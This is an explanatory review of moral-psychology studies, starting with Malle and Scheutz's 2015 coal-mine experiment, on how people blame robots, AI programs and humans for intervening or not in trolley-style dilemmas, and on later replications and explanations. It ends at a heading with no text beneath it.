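# Robots in the trolley dilemma: how people judge a robot and a human who face the same choice

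## What did the 2015 study ask, and what did it find?

The trolley dilemma is a thought experiment about a runaway vehicle that will kill several people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Philosophers have used it since the 1960s to test principles about killing and letting die. Psychologists give people a short story based on the dilemma and ask what the person in the story is permitted to do, or how much blame that person deserves afterwards. In 2015, Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, Matthias Scheutz, a computer scientist at Tufts University, and colleagues put a robot in that person's place.

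In *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) described their work as the first comparison of moral judgments about human and robot agents. From two online experiments with 316 people, they concluded that people expect a robot, more than a human, to sacrifice one person for the good of many, and blame it more than a human when it does not. They offered this finding as guidance for designing social robots, but later experiments have only partly confirmed it. The participants knew the robot only from a few paragraphs of text.

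### The trolley dilemma

The original case comes from Foot's (1967) essay *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*. Foot imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one narrow track onto another, with five men working on one track and one man on the other. Foot thought it clear that the driver should steer toward the one, and asked why a judge may not likewise frame and execute an innocent man to stop a mob from killing five hostages. One answer is the doctrine of double effect, which holds that a person may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect even though it would be wrong to aim at it. Foot preferred the explanation that the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to help them. The driver will injure somebody whatever happens and so should injure as few people as possible, but the judge would be injuring one man in order to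 help others.

In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) gave the decision to a bystander at a switch instead of the driver. Because the bystander is not driving the trolley, he lets five people die if he does nothing, but he kills one if he throws the switch. Foot's ranking of the two duties therefore seems to forbid him to throw it, but Thomson thought he was permitted to.

Psychologists use the term sacrificial dilemma for any story in which an agent can save several people only by an act that kills one. Intervention is called the utilitarian choice because it saves the most lives, and inaction is called the deontological choice because it keeps to a rule against killing even when more people die. These names describe only the options, not how anyone reasons. In *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021) say that they do not use the dilemma to find out which philosophical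 theory ordinary people prefer.

The distinction between side-effect and means-end dilemmas also matters for the 2015 study. In a side-effect dilemma, the one death is a by-product of saving the others, as when the bystander turns the trolley. In a means-end dilemma, the agent uses the victim to save them, as when someone pushes a man off a footbridge so that his body stops the trolley. Thomson considered a simple test for telling the two apart, though she thought it too crude to settle what is permissible. The death is a side effect if the agent could still have saved the five had the one person vanished just before the agent acted.

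### Three questions about one decision

Researchers have asked people to judge such stories in many ways, and the answers depend on the question. In *Moral Judgments*, a review of the field, Malle (2021) distinguishes several kinds of judgment, three of which appear in the 2015 study.

A permissibility judgment is about whether an agent would be allowed to do something it has not yet done. People make such judgments in light of general norms and use them to advise or warn. A wrongness judgment is a yes-or-no verdict on a decision the agent has already made, and it depends on the agent's reasons. In Malle's example, a father who hurts his daughter does wrong, but not if he is pulling sea urchin spines out of her foot. A blame judgment is more about the agent than the act, and it comes in degrees. People consider what the agent caused, whether the agent meant to, for what reasons, and whether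 the agent could have prevented the outcome.

A robot also needs different abilities for the three questions to apply to it. Komatsu and colleagues point out that it makes sense to judge what is permissible for a machine if the machine can follow rules. To blame a machine for a deliberate choice, people have to suppose that it can weigh conflicting reasons and decide among them for itself.

### The coal-mine story

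A repairman, or in the other version "an advanced state-of-the-art repair robot", is inspecting the rail system in a coal mine. The repairman or robot has reached a switch that can send a train onto either of two rails. Four miners are in a train that has lost its brakes and steering. If it stays on its path, it will crash into a massive wall and kill them. On the side rail, it would kill a single miner, who is wearing a headset against the noise of a power tool. The repairman or robot has to decide whether to direct the train toward the single miner.

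In *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, a companion study that used a modified version of the story, Scheutz and Malle explain that they chose a mine because it is easier to picture than the usual trolley scene and because a robot can replace the repairman without any other change to the plot. The agent is in roughly the same position as Thomson's bystander, since he did not set the train in motion, but he is at work and the switch is part of his job.

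Participants were split into four groups, each judging either a human or a robot that either diverted the train or did not. Experiment 1 had 157 participants and Experiment 2 had 159, so each group had about 40 people. In Experiment 1, participants first said whether diverting the train would be morally permissible. They then learned what the agent had decided and rated its blame from 0 to 100. Experiment 2 left out the permissibility question. Participants learned the decision, then said whether it was morally wrong and rated the agent's blame on the same scale.

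### The results

In Experiment 1, 65% of those who read about the repairman said he was permitted to divert the train, compared with 78% of those who read about the robot. The p-value for this gap is .08, meaning that if people in general saw no difference between the two agents, about eight samples in a hundred would still show a gap at least this large. The usual cutoff is five in a hundred, so the result is only suggestive.

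The remaining results compare all four groups.

| | Human, intervention | Human, inaction | Robot, intervention | Robot, inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, mean blame | 47.7 | 24.7 | 41.5 | 34.3 |
| Experiment 2, share calling the decision wrong | 49% | 15% | 13% | 30% |
| Experiment 2, mean blame | 59.9 | 11.7 | 39.7 | 29.2 |

The human-robot asymmetry is a difference between the two agents in how people judge intervention relative to inaction. For blame it can be worked out as a difference of differences:

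(human intervention − human inaction) − (robot intervention − robot inaction)

In Experiment 1, people blamed the repairman 23.0 points more for intervening than for doing nothing, and the robot 7.2 points more. The asymmetry is the difference between these gaps, 15.8 points. In Experiment 2 the gaps were 48.2 and 10.5, an asymmetry of 37.7. A general tendency to blame robots more or less than humans would not affect the asymmetry, because it would shift both of the robot's scores equally. There was hardly any such tendency. Averaged over the two decisions, blame in Experiment 1 was 36.2 for the human and 37.9 for the robot, and in Experiment 2 it was 35.8 and 34.5.

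The wrongness answers show a sharper contrast. Far more people said it was wrong for the repairman to divert the train than to leave it alone, while for the robot, more people said it was wrong to leave it alone (30%) than to divert it (13%). Scheutz and Malle report z = 3.4, p < .001 for this pattern. Most of it comes from judgments of diverting the train, which 49% called wrong for the repairman. The reversal for the robot rests on few people, because with about 40 participants in a group, 13% is about five people and 30% is about twelve.

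Malle later used these data to argue that "wrong" does not simply mean "not permissible". Since 65% thought the repairman was permitted to divert the train, about 35% should have called it wrong when he did so if the two meant the same thing, but 49% did. These percentages come from different experiments, the 65% from roughly 80 people and the 49% from roughly 40, so chance alone could produce the 14-point gap. Participants' typed explanations are better evidence. Voiklis and colleagues coded them and found that people defended their permissibility answers mainly by pointing to consequences, whereas for wrongness they more often cited a norm or the agent's state of mind. Malle also lists three studies by other researchers in which the different judgments rose and fell more or less together. He attributes this to those studies asking every question about a finished act and using rating scales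 throughout.

Many people blamed the robot for intervening even though they did not think it had done anything wrong. Only 13% called its intervention wrong, yet its mean blame rating for intervening was 39.7 out of 100. Even if all of those 13% had given the maximum rating, the other 87% must have averaged about 31. The philosopher Byron Williston, whom Scheutz and Malle cite, had argued for the opposite combination, that an agent in a dilemma may act wrongly and still not deserve blame.

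### How much the numbers can bear

In Experiment 2, the asymmetry in blame was statistically significant (p = .001) in a test of interaction, the standard check on whether a difference between differences could be zero. It accounted for 7% of the variance in the ratings, a respectable size for an experiment of this kind. The rest of the variance came mainly from disagreement between participants.

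These two figures give a rough standard error of 11 points for the asymmetry of 37.7, and so a 95% interval from about 16 to 59. If the ratings in Experiment 1 were about as scattered, the interval for its asymmetry of 15.8 is about −6 to 37, which includes zero. The asymmetry in Experiment 1 is in the same direction as in Experiment 2, but it would not establish the effect alone.

The interaction test covers the pattern across all four groups. The best-known claim in the abstract, that people blamed the robot more than the human for inaction, compares only two of those groups and is based on their means. Mean blame was 34.3 for the robot and 24.7 for the human in Experiment 1, and 29.2 and 11.7 in Experiment 2. By the same rough estimate, the 17.5-point gap in Experiment 2 is probably real, though its size is very uncertain, and the 9.6-point gap in Experiment 1 could easily be noise.

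The abstract's other claim is that people "more strongly expected" the robot to make the sacrifice. The permissibility question doesn't measure this, because people can think that someone may do a thing without thinking that he should. Everybody Thomson asked agreed that Foot's driver may turn the trolley, but only some thought that he must. The closest measure of expectation is the share of people who called inaction wrong, which was 30% for the robot (about twelve people) and 15% for the human (about six).

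*Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, a 2016 follow-up by Malle and Scheutz, reports that about 30% of the people in the original studies dismissed the idea that a machine could be a moral agent. This is premise rejection, a refusal to treat a machine as something that can do wrong or deserve blame. In the follow-up, such people often set the blame slider to zero. If these zeros stay in the averages, they narrow the gap between the robot's two scores. For example, if three people in ten give zero whatever the robot does, a gap of 15 points among the other seven shrinks to 10.5 overall. That could account for a small part of the asymmetry in Experiment 2, but not for the difference between 10.5 and the human's 48.2.

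### A common misreading

In both experiments, people on average blamed the robot more for intervention than for inaction (41.5 to 34.3 in one, 39.7 to 29.2 in the other), as they did the repairman. They also blamed the robot more than the human for inaction. The blame ratings therefore do not support the simpler version of the 2015 result that many readers know, in which people blame humans more for acting and robots more for failing to act.

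The simpler, incorrect version of the blame result comes from the researchers themselves. Malle and Scheutz open their 2016 abstract by describing a "previously discovered" asymmetry in which people blame robots more for inaction than for action, and they repeat this in the body of the paper, citing the 2015 study. The wrongness answers did reverse in this way, which may explain the error. In *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors*, Starr, Malle and Williams (2021) correctly write that the robot received more blame than the human for not making the sacrifice, but that both agents still received more blame for making it. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* also correctly reports, in its literature review, that robots received almost as much blame for refraining as for acting.

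In the neater version, a robot is blamed less for diverting the train than for doing nothing, but in the 2015 averages it is blamed slightly more. The robot's gaps of 7 and 10 points are small enough that the true difference could be zero or even slightly reversed. The safest summary is that people clearly preferred the repairman to do nothing and had no clear preference about what the robot did, at least when they assigned blame.

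### When the same person judges both agents

All the comparisons so far are between separate groups of people. Malle and colleagues also had participants judge the second agent after the first, and found that the order mattered. The companion study by Scheutz and Malle also found order effects, which were large enough to reverse the asymmetry between the robot and the human. When people judged the repairman first, 39% called his intervention wrong and 14% his inaction, compared with 24% and 16% for the robot that followed. The gap between intervention and inaction was 17 percentage points wider for the repairman, the same direction as in 2015. When people judged the robot first, 33% called its intervention wrong and 18% its inaction, compared with 39% and 35% for the repairman who followed. In that order, the gap was 11 points wider for the robot.

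Scheutz and Malle speculate that the agent judged first sets a standard for the next one. On this account, a robot that stands by does what people expect of a machine, and a man who then does the same looks passive by comparison. Whatever the cause, a within-person comparison mixes the difference between the agents with the effect of having just judged another one, so the separate groups are better evidence. However, each participant in those groups judged only one agent, so none of them said that a robot deserves more blame than a man. That comparison can only be made between the groups' averages.

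### Loose ends in the story

Scheutz and Malle also criticized the 2015 story, which was meant as a side-effect dilemma, because its wording in Experiment 2 was ambiguous. The train has no brakes, and readers are not told what would stop it on the side rail. They might assume that the rail is long enough for the train to slow down, or that hitting the miner slows it. Under Thomson's test, his death is a side effect in the first reading and a means in the second. Readers are also not told that the four miners would survive. Scheutz and Malle suggest that participants may have read the story one way for the man and the other way for the robot. If so, part of the asymmetry would reflect different readings of the story rather than different standards for humans and robots.

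The description of the robot was just as vague. Participants had only the phrase "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot" and no picture, and Malle and Scheutz later wondered whether people had imagined something like R2D2 or something like HAL. They also came to think that a phrase in the original story, "direct the train toward the single miner", draws attention to the victim. In their 2016 experiments, they expected the asymmetry to disappear with this wording, even though the 2015 study had found it with the same words.

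## Have later studies found the same thing?

Later experiments support a weaker version of the 2015 result. Several found the asymmetry in blame, though it was usually smaller, and others did not find it. None has reproduced the reversal in wrongness judgments. People's greater willingness to permit a robot than a human to intervene has reappeared in Japan but not in the United States, where the original study took place.

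### Mechanical and humanoid robots

In their 2016 paper, Malle and Scheutz added drawings to the coal-mine story to control which robot people had in mind. The agent was a repairman, a mechanical-looking robot, a humanoid robot or an "Artificial Intelligence (AI)" that watched the mine through surveillance cameras. The text about the two robots was identical. They also made the story clearer than in 2015 by telling readers that the train would slow down on the side rail and that the four miners would be saved.

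The first experiment had 633 participants from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Half read that the agent had to decide whether to "switch the train onto the side rail", and the other half read the victim-focused phrase from 2015, "direct the train toward the single miner". With the neutral wording, people blamed the repairman more for intervening (47.9 out of 100) than for doing nothing (27.8), but blamed the mechanical robot more for doing nothing (31.4) than for intervening (24.0). This asymmetry was 27.5 points (p = .014), and it disappeared with the victim-focused wording.

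The evidence that the wording matters is weaker than it looks, because an effect can be significant in one half of a sample and absent in the other by chance. A rough calculation from the published figures gives p = .08 for the difference between the two halves.

The paper's main conclusion, that people treat a mechanical robot differently from a human but treat a humanoid robot like a human, has a similar weakness. People blamed the repairman 20.1 points more for intervention than for inaction, the humanoid robot 10.3 points more, and the mechanical robot 7.4 points less. The humanoid robot did not differ significantly from the repairman, or from the mechanical robot (p = .11). The pattern for the AI also resembled the repairman's.

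A second experiment, with 941 participants, did not find the asymmetry, even with the neutral wording. People blamed the mechanical robot 13.4 points more for intervention than for inaction, not far from the 18.1 points for the human. Malle and Scheutz described this as a failure to replicate and ran a third experiment with 423 people, in which the agent could save the miners by opening a chute to drop a heavy cart onto the tracks and slow the train. Some participants saw a drawing of the agent and others read only the text.

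Participants who read only the text gave the human blame ratings of 53.0 for intervention and 22.3 for inaction, and gave the robot 26.4 for either. Malle and Scheutz report F(1,175) = 3.55, p = .031 for this asymmetry. The usual two-sided test would give about .06, so they appear to have used a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction and halves the p-value. Participants who saw drawings gave the human 49.9 and 32.2 and the mechanical robot 33.6 and 38.7, with p = .08 on a two-sided test. Neither result reaches the usual cutoff of .05 on a two-sided test, but they come from separate participants and show the asymmetry in the same direction, and combining them gives a p-value of about .01. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence for the asymmetry in blame.

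This experiment is weaker evidence about appearance. The humanoid robot and the AI again drew blame patterns similar to the human's, but the paper does not report a direct test between the two robots. In their 2021 study, Komatsu and colleagues gave participants a story without pictures and afterwards asked which of six pictured robots came closest to the one they had imagined. Participants' choices had no detectable relation to how much blame they assigned.

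None of the three 2016 experiments found a significant asymmetry between the robot and the human in which choice people judged wrong. In the chute story, 24% of participants said it was wrong for the mechanical robot not to intervene, and 18% said it was wrong for it to intervene. For the human, the figures were 20% and 25%. The pattern is in the same direction as in 2015, but differences this size could easily arise by chance (p = .31). Malle and Scheutz added that other recent studies in their laboratory had usually found no such effect, or only a weak one.

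### People who refuse to blame a machine

In all three experiments, many participants rejected the premise that an artificial agent can be judged morally. Malle and Scheutz identified these participants from the explanations they typed after each answer. Among people who judged an artificial agent, 12% to 17% rejected the idea that it could do wrong, and 23% to 36% rejected the idea that it could deserve blame. Such rejections were most common for the AI. In the illustrated chute story, 45% refused to blame it, compared with 26% for the robots.

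How researchers treat these people affects where the asymmetry appears. Starr and colleagues report that later studies consistently find that people blame a robot more than a human for inaction, but often blame the two similarly for intervention. In the 2016 experiment with 633 people, however, the mechanical robot received on average only 3.6 points more blame than the repairman for inaction, but 23.9 points less for intervention.

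Those averages include the people who rejected the premise, about 35% of those who judged the mechanical robot. If all of them set the slider to zero, everyone else must have given the robot an average blame rating of about 49 for inaction and 37 for intervention. The robot would then have received 21 points more blame than the repairman for inaction and only 11 points less for intervention.

Researchers can identify these participants only in the groups that judged a machine, so excluding them leaves people with the same outlook in the groups that judged a human. The two sets of participants are then no longer fully comparable, even though they were randomly assigned to their stories.

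### Japan and the United States

Komatsu tried a translation of the 2015 story in Japan in 2016 and did not find the American pattern, but the two studies differed in method. A 2021 paper by Komatsu and colleagues followed the original more closely, with 503 people from a Japanese crowdsourcing service. Its main comparisons excluded people who rejected the premise. Participants gave the human blame ratings of 38.3 for intervention and 22.0 for inaction, and gave the robot 36.3 and 30.4. The gap between intervention and inaction was 10.4 points larger for the human, which was borderline (p = .06). Most of that came from inaction, for which participants blamed the robot 8.4 points more than the human, a significant difference.

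The researchers then ran a version of the chute story in both countries at once, in which a miner working behind the cart would fall through the chute with it and die. After exclusions, the sample was 712 Japanese students and 422 Americans from Mechanical Turk. In the combined sample, people blamed the human and the robot almost equally for intervening (41.2 and 42.4), but they blamed the robot more for doing nothing (23.7, compared with 14.3 for the human). The gap between robot and human was 8.2 points larger for inaction than for intervention (p = .02).

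Komatsu and colleagues found no sign that the asymmetry differed between Japan and the United States, and they describe the pattern as parallel. But the American evidence is weak, because the extra blame for a robot's inaction was smaller in the American sample than in the Japanese one and was not statistically significant on its own. The researchers attribute this partly to the smaller number of Americans, and they point to two earlier American data sets with the chute story that showed a larger difference.

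They also looked at people who had said that intervention was permissible and then learned that the agent had done nothing. This group gave the robot almost 17 points more blame than the human, with similar results in both countries. The paper interprets inaction as a violation of these participants' norms, but they had said only that intervention was permissible, not that it was required.

The countries did differ on permissibility. In the chute story, 50.6% of Japanese participants said the robot was permitted to intervene, and 39.7% said the human was. The gap was about the same size in the Japanese experiment with the original story. Among Americans, the figures were 54.8% for the robot and 56.8% for the human. Komatsu and colleagues also reanalyzed the answers of 127 of the 157 people who had judged permissibility in 2015 and found a gap of only 8 points (p = .36).

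In Japan, 18.7% of those who judged the robot rejected the premise, compared with 25.1% in the United States. The Japanese participants were students with an average age of 21, while the Americans averaged almost 37, so age or education could explain some of the differences between the countries.

### The size of the effect

According to Komatsu and colleagues, Scheutz and Malle have averaged the asymmetry in blame over a series of studies with more than 3,000 American participants. The average effect size was d = 0.25, or about 1.5% of the variance in blame ratings. The asymmetry explained 7% of the variance in the second 2015 experiment and about 0.5% in the chute experiment in Japan and the United States.

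An experiment with four groups needs about 500 participants in total to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.25. With 160, roughly the size of each 2015 experiment, the chance is about one in three. A failure like the one in 2016 is therefore unsurprising even if the effect is real. Small experiments also tend to exaggerate the effects they detect, because only a large difference reaches significance in a small sample. This probably explains much of the decline in effect size since 2015.

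The same series of studies found no distinguishable difference in the norms people applied to humans and robots. This undercuts the subtitle of Malle and colleagues' 2015 paper, *People Apply Different Moral Norms to Human and Robot Agents*. A difference in blame remains, at least among Americans. Malle, Scheutz and five colleagues returned to the subject in *People's Judgments of Humans and Robots in a Classic Moral Dilemma*, which Brown University lists among Malle's publications as a 2025 article in the journal *Cognition*.

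### When the victim is the means

Scheutz and Malle tested a means-end version of the coal-mine story with 199 people. The text said that hitting the single miner would slow the train, so his body would save the other four. For the agent each participant judged first, 36% called intervention wrong and 16% called inaction wrong, and mean blame was 41.6 for intervention and 21.5 for inaction. The study found no difference between the human and the robot in either judgment.

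The result may mean that people hold humans and robots to the same standard when the agent uses the victim to save the others, but other explanations are possible. Scheutz and Malle changed more than what slowed the train. Their text also stressed that the four miners "can be saved" and "would survive", and they acknowledge that this emphasis might have affected the answers. The agent also had to decide whether to "direct the train toward the single miner", and the asymmetry disappeared with the same wording in their 2016 side-effect story. With 199 participants, the study could also easily have missed an effect of the usual size.

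Evgeniya Hristova and Maurice Grinberg, cognitive scientists at New Bulgarian University, compared the two kinds of dilemma in one experiment. In their story, a runaway trolley in a metallurgical plant is about to kill five workers, and the agent can stop it by pressing a button. In the side-effect version, the button drops a heavy container with a worker on top. In the means-end version, it releases the safety belt of a worker who, with his tools, is heavy enough to stop the trolley.

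In *Should Robots Kill?* (2015), Hristova and Grinberg reported how 159 people judged an agent that intervened. The agent was a man called Cyril, an automated control system called MARK21, or a humanoid robot called Keido, described as made of inorganic materials but thinking and feeling exactly as people do. In *Should Moral Decisions be Different for Human and Artificial Cognitive Agents?* (2016), they added judgments of inaction, which brought the total to 328 people.

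Before participants learned the agent's decision, they said what it should do. This question comes closer to measuring what people expect than the 2015 question about permissibility. In the larger data set, 70% said that Cyril should press the button, compared with 74% for Keido and 75% for MARK21. These differences were not significant. The kind of dilemma made a larger difference, with 83% favoring intervention in the side-effect version and 62% in the means-end version. The results give little support to the claim that people expect the sacrifice more strongly from a machine, although a difference of a few percentage points would be hard to detect with this many participants.

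An asymmetry did appear when participants rated how right the decision was, on a scale from 1 to 7. They rated intervention above inaction by 1.2 points for Keido and 1.6 for MARK21, but the difference for Cyril was not significant. (The 2016 paper gives Cyril's means as 3.7 for intervention and 4.2 for inaction, but its overall averages and the 2015 paper suggest that these are swapped.) The asymmetry for permissibility was borderline (p = .09), and Hristova and Grinberg report none for blame. Participants blamed Keido less than the others whether or not he intervened (an average of 2.5, against 3.1 for Cyril and 3.2 for MARK21).

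These results fit poorly with the 2016 finding that people judge a humanoid robot much as they judge a human. Keido resembled a human more closely than any drawing could, yet the ratings of rightness followed the same pattern for him as for MARK21. The comparison with Cyril has one flaw, which Hristova and Grinberg mention. The stories about the machines were set in 2050, while his had no date.

### Harsher judgments of AI

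Yuyan Zhang and colleagues, psychologists in China, found a different pattern in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*. They asked 195 undergraduates about a railway worker or an "artificial intelligence program" in the standard trolley dilemma. The students blamed the AI more than the worker (averages of 44.0 and 31.6, p = .001) and rated its behavior as less moral. The AI's decision made no detectable difference, and there was no asymmetry. Ratings of wrongness and permissibility did not differ between the agents.

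This partly fits the earlier work, because the AI received about 10 points more blame than the worker for inaction. But it also received about 15 points more for intervention. The students blamed the worker almost equally for either decision (31.4 and 31.9), so they didn't show the preference for human inaction that had produced most of the 2015 asymmetry. The published standard errors are compatible with an asymmetry between about −20 and 10 points. That range excludes the sizes reported in 2015 but includes the 8.2 points in the study of Japan and the United States.

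Zhang and colleagues gave another 194 students the footbridge dilemma, a means-end case. The students blamed intervention (53.2) more than inaction (38.1) and did not distinguish between the human and the AI. This agrees with Scheutz and Malle's means-end result.

In a third experiment, 236 students read both dilemmas. The abstract presents the results as consistent with the first two experiments, but the students did not repeat the extra blame for AI. In the trolley dilemma, they gave the worker 47.7 for intervention and 34.0 for inaction, and the AI 44.4 for each. This looks like the 2015 pattern, since the gap between intervention and inaction was 13.6 points larger for the worker than for the AI. The paper does not test this asymmetry separately, and a rough calculation from the standard errors gives p = .06. The same trolley story therefore produced a slightly negative asymmetry in one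 experiment and a clearly positive one in the other, as one would expect if samples of about 200 are too small to measure it.

The table shows whether each study found the asymmetry between intervention and inaction. "Borderline" means a two-sided p-value between .05 and .10.

| Study | Machine | Dilemma | Judgment | Asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malle and Scheutz, 633 people | Mechanical robot, neutral wording | Side-effect | Blame | Yes |
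| Same experiment | Mechanical robot, victim wording | Side-effect | Blame | No |
| Same experiment | Humanoid robot; AI | Side-effect | Blame | No |
| Malle and Scheutz, 941 people | Mechanical robot | Side-effect | Blame | No |
| Malle and Scheutz, 423 people | Robot in text only; mechanical robot | Chute | Blame | Borderline in each |
| Malle and Scheutz, all three | Mechanical robot | Side-effect; chute | Wrongness | No |
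| Komatsu and colleagues, Japan | Robot | Side-effect | Blame | Borderline |
| Komatsu and colleagues, Japan and US | Robot | Chute | Blame | Yes, small |
| Scheutz and Malle | Robot | Means-end | Wrongness, blame | No |
| Hristova and Grinberg | Humanoid robot; automated system | Both kinds | Rightness | Yes |
| Same experiment | Humanoid robot; automated system | Both kinds | Blame | No |
| Zhang and colleagues, first two experiments | AI program | Trolley; footbridge | Wrongness, blame | No |
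| Zhang and colleagues, third experiment | AI program | Trolley | Blame | Borderline, by rough calculation |

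## Why would people judge a robot and a human differently for the same decision?

People might blame a robot and a human differently for either of two reasons, and researchers cannot tell which from blame ratings alone. People might hold the two to different norms, thinking that a robot ought to divert the train but that a human may choose not to. Or they might think that both ought to do the same thing, but blame one less because it has a better excuse. To find out, researchers have to ask participants what the agent should do before telling them what it did, and then ask about blame separately.

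Most of the evidence from questions about permissibility and wrongness, including the series of studies by Scheutz and Malle, suggests that people apply the same norms to robots and humans. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* also cites Komatsu and colleagues' finding that wrongness judgments depended on neither the agent nor the decision. The main exception is the Japanese data, in which more people said it was permissible for the robot to intervene than for the human.

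### A norm of saving the most lives

The simplest explanation is that people expect a machine to decide by counting lives but accept that a human may have other scruples. This predicts the result of the second 2015 experiment, in which participants blamed the robot more than the man for doing nothing and less for intervening. It also predicts that people will want robots to save the larger number in other kinds of stories.

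The coal-mine story can't distinguish people who want robots to save as many lives as possible from people who simply dislike robots that stand idle, because the agent can save the most lives only by acting. Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues (2023) make this point in *Innocence over utilitarianism* and suggest that an inactive robot may lead people to wonder why anyone gave it the job. They therefore wrote a story without the option of doing nothing. Two drunken motorboaters crash into a fisherman's boat, and all three end up in the sea, too far apart for a lifeguard to reach everyone. The lifeguard, human or robot, has time to rescue either the two who caused the accident or the innocent fisherman.

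Across eight experiments with 3,752 people, participants judged a robot more favorably for rescuing one innocent fisherman than for rescuing two motorboaters. In the first experiment, they did not judge a human more negatively for choosing the motorboaters. A web survey of about 19,000 people produced the same pattern. People preferred that the robot save the larger number only when everyone in the water was equally innocent or equally at fault. Innocence therefore seems able to outweigh numbers when people judge a robot's choice.

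Sundvall and colleagues conclude that people hold robots more strictly than humans to whichever norm stands out most in the story. They also cite a study in which people judged a robot nurse more harshly than a human nurse for medicating a patient by force, but no more harshly for refusing to. The norm in that study protects the patient's will and doesn't concern the number of lives saved.

Stricter standards for robots do not easily explain the coal mine results, however. In the lifeguard story, people distinguished between the robot's two choices more than between the human's, but in the 2015 coal mine study they distinguished more between the human's. A defender could reply that saving lives and not killing conflict in the mine, so a robot held strictly to both norms would be blamed for either choice. But then the robot should have received more blame than the man for diverting the train,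 and on average it received less.

### Sympathy for a human who will not kill

Another explanation is that people hold the robot and the human to the same norm but more readily excuse the human for breaking it. They may think that the repairman ought to divert the train and still understand why he could not bring himself to kill a man, while having no such sympathy for a robot. Starr and colleagues call the human's refusal "understandable" and say that people blame him less for it. If this explanation is right, people should blame the robot more than the human for doing nothing, but blame them almost equally for diverting the train.

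The sympathy explanation requires the difference between the robot and the human to lie in blame for inaction, and Komatsu and colleagues found this pattern with the chute story. The 2015 data seem to fit less well, because about half of the asymmetry in the second experiment came from the robot receiving less blame than the human for intervening. That half could be due to participants who rejected the premise that a robot can be blamed. Suppose that 30% of those who judged the robot gave it zero for this reason, and that their ratings stayed in the averages. The remaining participants would then have given the robot about 57 points for intervention and 42 for inaction, compared with 59.9 and 11.7 for the human. Nearly the whole difference would then lie in inaction.

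Starr and colleagues suggest that people may think better of a human adviser who recommends sacrificing someone, even though they are lenient toward a human who has to make the decision and refrains from the sacrifice. This would make sense if people excused only the person who has to do the killing. But Sundvall and colleagues, summarizing the same study, report that people also blamed human advisers less than robot advisers for recommending inaction, even though an adviser does not have to kill anyone.

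For this explanation to hold, the sympathy also has to be quite specific. If people felt for anyone facing a terrible choice, they should also have been lenient toward the repairman who diverted the train, but they blamed him most of all. The explanation is harder to reconcile with a story about a drone pilot, in which people blamed a human more than a machine for refusing to kill.

### The pilot's orders

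Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, in *AI in the Sky* (2019), took their story from the film *Eye in the Sky*. Military and legal commanders have approved a missile strike on terrorists planning a suicide bombing, but the strike puts a child's life at risk. A human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI either launches the missile or cancels the strike. Launching is the utilitarian choice, since it risks one child's life to prevent an attack.

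For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 720 people from Mechanical Turk and excluded those who denied that the machine could be a moral agent (29% of participants in the AI groups and 51% in the drone groups). Among the rest, 26% said it was wrong for the pilot to cancel and 15% said it was wrong for him to launch. For the machines, the figures were 20% and 28%. Blame followed the same pattern, and the gap in blame between canceling and launching was 14.4 points wider for the pilot than for the machines (p = .017). In a second experiment, which compared the pilot with the AI and had 549 participants, the difference was 19.2 points (p = .003).

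This asymmetry is about as large as the average in the American trolley studies, but it runs in the other direction. People blamed the drone and the AI less than the pilot for canceling, when we would expect them to blame the machines more if they wanted machines in particular to make the utilitarian choice. They also did not expect different decisions from the three agents. Before learning what had happened, 83% said that the pilot should launch, 83% said that the AI should, and 80% said that the drone should.

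Malle and colleagues infer that people saw different justifications for the human pilot and the machine. The pilot belongs to a chain of command that has approved the strike, so he can say he followed orders if he launches, but he has gone against them if he cancels. People may see a machine as outside this chain of command, so the approval neither excuses it for launching nor counts against it for canceling.

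The third experiment, with 556 people, tested this by changing how independent each agent was. In one version, the pilot checked in with his commanders and they gave him full authority to decide. People blamed the ordinary pilot over 20 points more for canceling than for launching, but the authorized pilot only 8.5 points more. In the drone's story, the researchers deleted the word "autonomous" after the first mention to make the drone seem more like part of the command structure. The asymmetry between drone and pilot then fell to d = 0.11 and was no longer significant.

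Both changes went in the predicted direction, but the evidence is weak. The difference between the two pilots had a p-value of .07. The asymmetry was smaller for the drone than in the second experiment, where it was d = 0.26, but a rough comparison gives a p-value of about .2, so the drop could be due to chance. The researchers also call the evidence tentative.

Nobody has ordered the repairman in the coal mine to do anything, so the explanation needs a different justification there, perhaps his reluctance to kill. One general account then covers both stories. People apply the same norm to the human and the machine, but the human's circumstances can excuse a decision or make it worse in ways that don't apply to the machine. This account fits the data better than a special norm for robots does. However, a researcher who already knows the result can usually think of a justification that would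 produce it. A convincing test would have to predict from the story alone which decision the human's role excuses.

### Violations without a dilemma

If justifications make the difference, people should blame humans and machines similarly when there is little to justify. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) studied stories about automated driving, medicine and military decisions in which a human and a machine each act independently and contribute to a harmful outcome. In two experiments, people blamed agents who violated a norm more than those who conformed to it, and this effect did not differ between humans and machines. In a third, more blame for one agent meant less for the other, whichever of them was the machine. Meier and colleagues conclude that people hold machines they see as autonomous to the same moral standards as humans.

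The result supports the view that norms are shared, but it does not contradict the trolley findings. Every option in a dilemma breaks some norm, so people's judgments depend largely on the agent's reasons and excuses. In these stories, an agent could follow the norms. The three experiments also had 628 participants in total, which may have been too few to detect a difference as small as the one in the trolley studies.

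Findings outside dilemmas are less uniform. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* describes research in which people judged AI less harshly than humans for breaking moral norms, and several studies in which people blamed machines as much as humans or more. It concludes that how people judge machines relative to humans seems to depend strongly on context.

### How much mind the machine has

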